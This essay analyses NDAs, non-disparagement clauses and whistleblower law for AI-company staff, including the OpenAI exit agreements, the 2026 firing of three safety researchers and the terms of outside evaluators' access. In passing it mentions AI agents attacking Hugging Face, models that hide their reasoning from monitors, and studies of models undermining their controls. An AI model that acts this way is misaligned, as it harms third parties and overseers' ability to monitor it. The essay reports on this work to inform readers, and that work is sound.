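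Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and later founded METR, thinks NDAs discourage criticism more than non-disparagement clauses do. In comments reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), she points out that an NDA already blocks criticism based on anything the critic saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information. That added restriction still matters, because former staff are often best able to explain why a published test is weak.

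### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement contained both promises, and the ban on criticism lasted for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to Vox's first report on the agreement, which Willison quotes. Staff who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose their vested (already earned) equity, which was often the largest part of their pay.

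A second Vox report showed how OpenAI pressured people to sign. A letter gave them 60 days to accept a release of claims if they wanted to keep their equity, but in two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead warned that it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional chances for staff of a private company to sell their shares.

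Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to develop advanced AI responsibly. He understood that refusing to sign the agreement would cost him his equity, but he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) credits his refusal with revealing the terms, since people who had signed could not discuss them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired, says he also turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign.

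Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first Vox report, and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then obtained incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. All three signatures on the documents were Altman's. They make his explanation harder to accept, though he may not have read the documents closely.

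On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. CNBC reported that the company also said it would release them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless it had promised not to disparage them in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

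Some of the emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, but the one sent to Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, released him from it. Mowshowitz argued that the company's statement was not binding, because former staff had given nothing in return and the company could change its mind. This objection is fair for a statement of intention but weaker for a release like Schlatter's, because California law allows a written release without anything in return. Someone who received only the statement of intention could still argue that they had relied on it when they spoke out.

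Schlatter's email released him from his promise not to criticise OpenAI, but it did not allow him to reveal that he had made the promise, so he asked for permission before telling anyone.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published the open letter "A Right to Warn". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

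The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity. It would set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. It would let staff discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets. Under the last principle, which went furthest, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories agreed that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, but wanted them free to go public until one existed.

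Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the request "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that some disclosures could themselves be dangerous. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

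Achiam overstated how much freedom the letter would give staff, since the letter asked them to use internal and official channels first wherever good ones existed. But it did not say who would decide that a process had failed, and an employee who has just lost an argument is poorly placed to judge. Mowshowitz accepted the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He still wanted companies to promise not to sue people who raise the alarm, even if the companies reserve the right to fire them.

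### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI employees also filed a complaint with the SEC. In a letter of 1 July 2024 to the agency's chairman, whistleblowers asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They also asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract that contained an NDA, Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* reports.

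Besides the non-disparagement clauses, OpenAI allegedly required staff to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids any action to impede someone from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement".

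The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over separation agreements that let former staff report to the government but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC can also act without showing that an agreement silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, the contractor KBR paid $130,000 even though the agency knew of nobody KBR had prevented from reporting.

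If the allegations against OpenAI were true, its agreements were at least as restrictive as Monolith's. But a similar penalty would have meant little to a company then worth about $80 billion. The rule is also limited to communication with the SEC about securities law. The complainants argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues observe that, by this logic, staff at a company that had made no such commitments would have nothing to report.

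Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August 2024. OpenAI replied that in May it had voided non-disparagement provisions for "all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). This claim was broader than the company's statement in May, which excluded mutual clauses. The SEC complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues. The SEC generally investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it.

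### When a court will not enforce the promise

A court can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy. If no statute settles the matter, American judges generally weigh the interest in enforcing the promise against the policy that enforcement would harm. They consider what the parties could fairly expect, how strongly statutes and past decisions support the policy, and whether refusing enforcement would advance the policy.

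In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), employees of a drug company had promised in settlements not to help the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal discrimination agency, investigate sexual harassment there. A federal appeals court held that the company could not stop them from talking to the agency, because its investigations depend on people coming forward. The judge in Charles Erhart's case against his bank used similar reasoning to protect Erhart's reports to regulators.

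These decisions favour the tester most in version A, if the tester reports the company's false statement confidentially to the attorney general. The state has a strong interest in hearing about it, and the report doesn't give the secret to a competitor. A disclosure to a newspaper is harder to defend, especially if the tester hands over the prompt file. A court that refuses to enforce the NDA against the report to the attorney general may still enforce the rest of the agreement, including the promise not to tell reporters.

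California's SB 53 bans contracts that prevent protected reports. That should stop the company from using its NDA to block a report to the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law, as in version B. It is less clear whether the ban covers an exit agreement, because the person may no longer be an "employee" when the company tries to enforce the agreement.

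Another California law bars employers from using exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, whether to officials or anyone else. A former tester in version A might rely on it to speak publicly about the false statement, though the company would dispute that deceiving customers is an act "in the workplace". The law still lets employers protect trade secrets, and it would not help the tester in version B.

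### Why people keep quiet anyway

An unenforceable confidentiality clause can still discourage people who do not know it is unenforceable. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee believed that using government channels would have broken their confidentiality agreements. In many cases that belief would be wrong. One response does not show how common the mistake is, but an employee who makes it may never ask a lawyer.

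Someone who does ask may learn only that the clause is probably unenforceable. Testing that advice could mean paying for a lawsuit against a company with far more money. If the contract requires arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. The proceedings are usually confidential and set no precedent, so one former employee's win does little to reassure others.

A company can use equity to influence current and former employees without suing them. OpenAI's documents gave it complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers, so even without cancelling someone's shares, it could make them very hard to sell. In at least two offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of shares while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI said in 2024 that it expected to keep offering both groups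 the same price, which was some reassurance, but it did not promise to let every critic sell.

People also have reasons to keep quiet that no change in contract law would remove. Barnes says the threat of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She wanted a reputation for honouring what she signed, so that laboratories would trust her with confidential information. She also says companies can respond to criticism by collaborating less with the critic or making life harder for the critic's former colleagues.

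### What the companies now promise

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowing policies, describes OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive among frontier developers. The policy (OpenAI, 2026) prohibits retaliation against employees, contractors and interns who raise safety concerns in good faith, even about dangers that break no law. They can go to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California attorney general's hotline, without telling the company first. The policy also mentions reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues, so it should cover the tester in version B.

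The policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy says this check is not a formal investigation. If senior managers had seen the tester's result and decided to release the model anyway, the team could conclude that the process had worked.

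OpenAI still lists unauthorised disclosures, "including media leaks", as misconduct. It said in the announcement accompanying the policy that confidentiality agreements forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It cited the technology's importance to national security as a reason.

Anthropic makes a clearer promise about criticism. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If an agreement does contain a non-disparagement clause, the person must remain free to raise safety concerns and to say that the clause exists. Under that rule, Schlatter would not have needed to send his email. The promise does not cover confidentiality, so a former Anthropic tester could criticise a published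 risk report but could still break an NDA by revealing an unpublished test result.

In the same policy, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly when staff report that it is not following the policy, and to protect them from retaliation. Staff can report anonymously and choose between at least two recipients. Anthropic published separate rules for these reports in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described the rules as incomplete because they did not cover other kinds of misconduct.

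The other large developers had published less. Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025 and relied on Google's code of conduct, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Under that code, staff can always report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, but that would not help someone who knows only of a lawful danger. In its July 2025 review, the institute found only fragments of Meta's policy in public. xAI appears to have said in the institute's November survey that it had a policy but kept it private (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)).

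None of the published documents adopts the letter's fourth principle. The anonymous channels at OpenAI and Anthropic send reports to people inside each company, whereas the letter called for one that reached regulators and an independent organisation as well.

A published policy is also weaker than a signed contract. California courts sometimes treat a workplace policy as part of the employment agreement, but in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) the state's highest court let an employer withdraw an open-ended promise of job security after reasonable notice. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic says it will publish any change by the day it takes effect, so staff might get no warning.

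The policies can still help an employee who sues. If OpenAI fired a tester for going to the attorney general, the tester could use the company's assurance that staff are "always free" to do so as evidence against it. A large frontier developer that includes a reporting promise in the safety framework required by SB 53 could face a civil penalty for breaking it. Anthropic's policy may not count as part of that framework, because the company says it handles some legal requirements in separate documents. A tester who relies on any of these promises should check which document contains it and keep a copy of the version in force on the day of the report.

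## May employees share safety findings with outside evaluators?

The tester in San Francisco might prefer to share the finding with an outside evaluator such as METR, whose staff may already work in the same building. But SB 53 does not list evaluators among the people an employee may tell, and the DTSA's immunity covers only disclosures to officials or lawyers and in sealed court filings. The tester would mostly have to rely on the company's permission. In October 2026 three researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs in a dispute that is partly about how far such permission went.

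### What the company's consent covers

Under the DTSA, disclosing a trade secret is not misappropriation if the owner has given "express or implied consent". If a company has agreed to let METR see its test scores, an employee who sends METR those scores has not misappropriated them. A lawsuit would therefore depend on the scope of the employee's authority, including what information the employee could share and with whom.

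Consent can be express, as in a contract with the evaluator or an email from a manager, or implied, for instance if managers have watched staff send drafts to outside researchers for a year without objecting. American agency law, which decides when one person may act for another, generally gives employees authority to do what they reasonably believe the employer wants, based on what the employer has said and done. A sincere belief that the disclosure would benefit the public does not create authority, and neither does approval from a manager who the employee knows has no power to give it.

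An employee might also use a forbidden app to send permitted information to a permitted person. That may break company policy or a contract, but it is harder to call misappropriation, because the company had agreed that this person could have the information. The company can still fire an at-will employee for it.

The evaluator usually faces less legal risk than the employee. For example, if the company has named someone as its contact, METR can reasonably assume that this person is authorized to share what they send, unless something about the material suggests otherwise.

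### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was the main technical contact for the inquiry, and outside researchers spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a research vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

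Balesni was trying to preserve the chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people check what a model is planning. He and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the subject, which Wang co-authored. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that would let models reason longer without writing as much down. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, so Greenblatt was dealing with both men on different subjects.

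Wang had campaigned to slow AI development. She and more than a thousand other staff at AI companies signed a July petition asking the US government to "pace" the most advanced work.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

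OpenAI fired three safety researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The article also reports that a man had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, which may help explain why it was so worried about secrets.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different explanations. Korbak says the company told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations,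 which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property.

Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Financial Express quotes her as saying that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that IT staff ignored her request to remove it. She said the inbox appeared mixed with her own on her phone, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately.

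OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers because a thorough investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three broke policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

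The researchers defended themselves in a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, which they published on 8 October. They wrote that Korbak had believed he was acting within company policy during an investigation for which OpenAI was still working out the rules, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep its models monitorable and to support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked it to state clearly how staff may work with them.

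OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In a public reply the next day, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It was no more specific than that (Associated Press, 2026), and it has not said publicly which information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is common practice and may protect both the people concerned and the company. Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI, accepts that it could have good reasons it cannot easily share. As of early December 2026, neither side seems to have announced a lawsuit or a settlement, and no court or agency appears to have published a finding.

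### How far did their authority go?

OpenAI gave Korbak the job of talking to METR about the Hugging Face attack, so his authority to do that seems hard to dispute. That authority probably extended to talking to Greenblatt while Greenblatt worked for METR. It would not automatically have covered other secrets, such as the design of Astra, and OpenAI could also argue that it covered only approved channels. Korbak says he used the company's internal Slack as well as Signal, so OpenAI at least had a record of some of what he told Greenblatt.

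Balesni's case would depend on the wording of the permission he describes and on what was left in the proposal after he edited it. A request that companies avoid a certain design can suggest that one of them is building it, even without technical details. But Greenblatt had already written a similar proposal, so he may have learned little from Balesni's.

Wang's account does not involve evaluators, because it concerns what she opened, and she says she shared the email's contents with nobody. If OpenAI did not object to her access, it presumably has another objection it has not made public.

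The disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove its case. If OpenAI sued for misappropriation, it would have to prove what the researchers disclosed, and it may no longer be able to. The researchers, in turn, cannot use the missing messages to show that they kept to permitted subjects. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. People generally have to preserve evidence only once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so using the setting before then is not misconduct in itself. An employee who switches it on after an investigator calls faces much greater legal risk.

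Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to require access to an employee's personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text messages. But employers keep any existing right to request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception, and the strength of its argument might depend on whether the investigators asked for particular chats or looked through the whole phone.

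### Did their warnings contribute?

An employee who made an unprotected disclosure to an evaluator may have given the same warning to a manager earlier, and that earlier warning may be protected. A company that fires someone for a protected internal report cannot avoid liability merely by pointing to an unprotected conversation with an evaluator such as METR. It would have to show that it would have fired them for that conversation alone.

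Under SB 53, the three researchers would first have to identify a protected report, meaning a warning about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, made to a manager or another recipient the act lists. A warning that a particular model was hiding its reasoning, so the company's monitors could miss an attack, might qualify. A proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs looks more like policy advocacy. Korbak's complaint that METR lacked access might qualify if he connected it to a misleading public statement about oversight. Each researcher would also have to show that their job made them a covered employee, which seems likely for at least some safety staff but is not automatic.

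Wang might have another argument under sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which restrict employers from controlling or punishing their employees' political activity. The California Supreme Court has interpreted political activity to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. Asking the government to slow AI development would probably count. But most of the other signatories at OpenAI evidently kept their jobs, so she would need evidence that her signature, or her prominence in the campaign, influenced the people who fired her.

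An employee who can identify a protected report must then connect it to the dismissal. Proof that the company's stated reason was a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one, is strong evidence of retaliation, but SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not require it. The employee need only show that the report contributed to the decision. A company that sincerely believed the employee had leaked information could therefore still lose if it was also punishing them for the report and could not prove that it would have fired them anyway. Courts still use an older test, which is less favorable to employees, for claims of dismissal against public policy. Under that test, once the employer gives a lawful reason, the employee must produce evidence that the reason was a pretext for retaliation. An employer's honest mistake about whether the employee broke a rule is usually not a pretext.

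A court would look at who decided to fire the employee and whether they knew about the warnings. It would compare the reasons the company gave at the time with what it said later, and check whether the company followed its normal disciplinary procedure and how it treated others who had done the same thing. If dozens of OpenAI staff used Signal with outside researchers and only three outspoken ones lost their jobs over it, that would help the three, though their case would be weaker if the company had also fired people in other departments for similar conduct.

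The public record partly supports both sides. The dismissals came within weeks of Balesni's proposal and METR's report on Hugging Face, which METR published on 26 August, according to a letter from Casar's office. Korbak says nothing was in writing, and OpenAI's remark about the inbox is hard to reconcile with what Wang says the company told her. But the leak investigation also explains the timing, and OpenAI apparently interviewed other employees too. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but glad he was allowed to say so. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but the company announced a new agreement with METR in November.

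None of this is enough to decide whether the stated reason was a pretext. The most useful evidence would be the investigation file. OpenAI might claim that the file is privileged, but an employer that relies on its investigation to defend a dismissal usually has to disclose at least some of the findings.

### Lemoine and Aschenbrenner

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA for hateful language when he became convinced it was sentient. He told Google executives this in April 2022, and they rejected the claim. He then invited a lawyer to represent the chatbot and spoke to congressional staff about what he considered unethical conduct by the company. Google put him on paid leave on 6 June for breaking its confidentiality policy. Five days later, he published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google fired him in July, calling his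 claims "wholly unfounded" and saying he had persistently violated its rules on employment and data security.

Lemoine did not have permission to publish the transcript. His claim did not concern a danger to the public or, on its face, a violation of law. His conversations with congressional staff might have had some protection if he was reporting illegal conduct, but that protection would not have covered publishing the transcript. Google would have had trouble showing that a chat about a machine's feelings gave rivals a competitive advantage, but it did not need to show that to fire him.

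Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to the 2026 dispute. OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks that nobody specified at the time, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Two months later, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz summarised, Aschenbrenner said he had sent some board members a memo after a security incident, arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He says OpenAI's human-resources department gave him a warning for it.

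The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared safety ideas this way. He says that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a date he thought the company had already discussed in public. He also says the company told him the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

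If Aschenbrenner could prove that conversation took place, it would be unusually direct evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. Korbak and Balesni have described no comparable evidence. But Aschenbrenner would have struggled to show that the law protected the memo, because weak security was not in itself illegal and California's general whistleblower statute requires a suspected violation of the law. A similar memo today might be protected under SB 53 if it showed that the company was not protecting its model weights as it had promised in its published framework.

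Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner relied partly on informal practice. Implied consent can protect such an employee from a trade-secret claim, but it gives little protection against being fired, because the company can later decide that the practice was never allowed.

### What evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic made the promise because it can't publish everything relevant to safety without helping attackers or competitors. An evaluator can examine that material in confidence and publish conclusions about it.

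According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

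Even a narrow power to redact can remove much of the evidence. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers at least know that the evidence exists and what METR concluded from it.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each covers a particular project:

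- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using samples of the model from different stages of training and the records of its monitors. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
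- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly anything in an unpublished test result, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The publication ban is the more serious restriction for a danger like the one the San Francisco tester found, because the public might hear nothing about it until the model's release. But Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give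 the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential for Apollo to have a similar right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

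### May staff speak freely to them?

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is close to general consent to share anything outside the excluded categories. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR about a worrying test result is probably acting with the company's permission, even if no manager approved it.

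At OpenAI the same conversation could be unauthorised. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but an employee who wants to complain about a manager may not want the company to know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss problems with one another.

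Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule makes some sense because an employee can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to correct. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't find other evidence. Apollo may still say that the company declined to confirm something.

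These restrictions probably do not violate SB 53's ban on rules that prevent protected reports, because a conversation with an evaluator is not a protected report. But OpenAI could not use them to stop a covered employee from reporting the same danger to the attorney general.

An approved list partly meets the fired researchers' request for clear rules, since people on it know they may talk. But it also implies that most employees should stay away from outside evaluators. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. After three dismissals, a published list may not reassure even the people named on it.

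The evaluators are under restrictions too. An assessor who discovers something illegal at OpenAI is not an OpenAI employee, so SB 53 would not protect them if the company ended their access. But the DTSA's immunity also covers non-employees, so the assessor could still rely on it when confidentially reporting the suspected violation to an official.

### The tester talks to METR

If the tester's company has an agreement like Anthropic's, the tester can probably give METR the finding, the scores and the prompt file, provided the file reveals nothing about the model's architecture. This holds in both versions of the case, because the company's consent does not depend on whether it has broken a law. Using the company's own systems would be sensible, because they record exactly what the tester shared.

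If a manager then tells the tester not to mention the finding to METR, the tester can no longer assume that the company wants them to volunteer it, though METR may still be entitled to find the result for itself. The tester could ask for the instruction in writing and point out that it seems to conflict with the agreement. If the company has told the public that METR sees everything relevant to safety, the instruction may also be evidence that the statement was misleading, which the tester could report to the attorney general.

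Under an agreement like Apollo's, a tester who is not on the approved list should ask to be added before telling the evaluator anything of substance, though asking will reveal to the company that the tester has something to say. A tester who fears the company's reaction should first report the danger to a manager in writing, or go straight to the attorney general, because those reports can be protected even if the company never lets the tester speak to the evaluator.

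## How do European and British law treat the same disclosure?

Suppose the company transfers the tester from San Francisco to its Dublin or London office. European and British law favour confidential reports, as the DTSA's immunity does, but unlike the DTSA's immunity, they sometimes protect people who go to a newspaper. British law also protects workers in any job who warn of a danger, even if their employer has broken no law.

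### The exception in EU trade-secret law

The European Union adopted its Trade Secrets Directive in June 2016. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their national laws, so a tester in Dublin would rely on the Irish rules that implement it. The directive's definition of a trade secret is close to the American one, but its preamble describes commercial value more broadly, including cases where a leak would harm the holder's business or financial interests. An embarrassing test result is therefore more likely to be a trade secret in Dublin than in San Francisco.

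Article 5(b) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive excuses a person who discloses a trade secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if they act to protect the general public interest. A court must then dismiss the owner's claim, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex. The exception doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure, so it can cover a disclosure to a newspaper. It also covers acquiring the secret.

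According to Abazi (2016), the European Commission showed little regard for whistleblowers in its original proposal, and the European Parliament successfully pushed for better exceptions. The German business groups BDI and BDA complained in *Trade secrets* (2016) that the result protected informants too strongly.

The exception in Article 5(b) probably covers disclosures about some lawful conduct, because "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" would add little if they meant only illegal acts. In version B, where the company has apparently broken no law, the tester could argue that it is wrongdoing to prepare to launch a model that the company knows helps with biological weapons. That argument would fail if the company had found the problem and was trying to fix it. A European Parliament summary suggests that a person who was mistaken could still be protected if they had every reason to believe in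 good faith that the exception applied.

Article 5(b) bars only trade-secret claims, so it does not stop the company from firing the tester.

### What the Whistleblower Directive protects

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, protects whistleblowers from retaliation and lawsuits. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection and network security. An act that defeats the purpose of those rules counts as a breach even if it is technically lawful. People can also report a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen or that someone is trying to conceal one. The directive does not cover dangers unconnected to any EU rule.

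The EU Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, whatever their duties. It also protects colleagues who could suffer retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower.

Employers with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Member states must encourage workers to use this channel first if it is safe and likely to be effective, but a worker may go straight to a public authority. In either case, the worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it.

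Under Article 21, a worker who meets these conditions has not broken any restriction on disclosure, such as an NDA. The worker is not liable for the report if they reasonably believed it was necessary to reveal a breach. The article expressly mentions claims over trade secrets, copyright, defamation and data protection. An employer cannot use a contract to remove these rights, and member states must penalise employers who bring vexatious proceedings against whistleblowers.

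The burden of proof also favours the worker. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must justify its actions. In California, the employee first has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

The directive's protection also covers how the worker got the information, unless getting it was itself a crime. A tester who copies a file in breach of company policy may therefore be protected, but one who hacks into a colleague's account is not. The directive does not override national rules on classified information or legal privilege.

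### When a worker may go public

Article 15 protects a public disclosure in two situations. In the first, the worker has reported to an authority, which has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The worker does not have to report inside the company first.

In the second, the worker can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for instance because it could cause irreversible damage. They can also do so if they show that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the employer or someone may destroy the evidence.

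A model that helps people make biological weapons could cause irreversible damage. The danger is easier to call imminent if the company plans to launch on Monday than if the launch is a year away and the authority has time to act.

The protection from lawsuits covers a public disclosure only if the worker reasonably believes it is necessary to reveal the breach. The tester would therefore struggle to justify publishing the prompt file.

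### The AI Act's link to the directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive did not automatically protect people who made such reports from retaliation.

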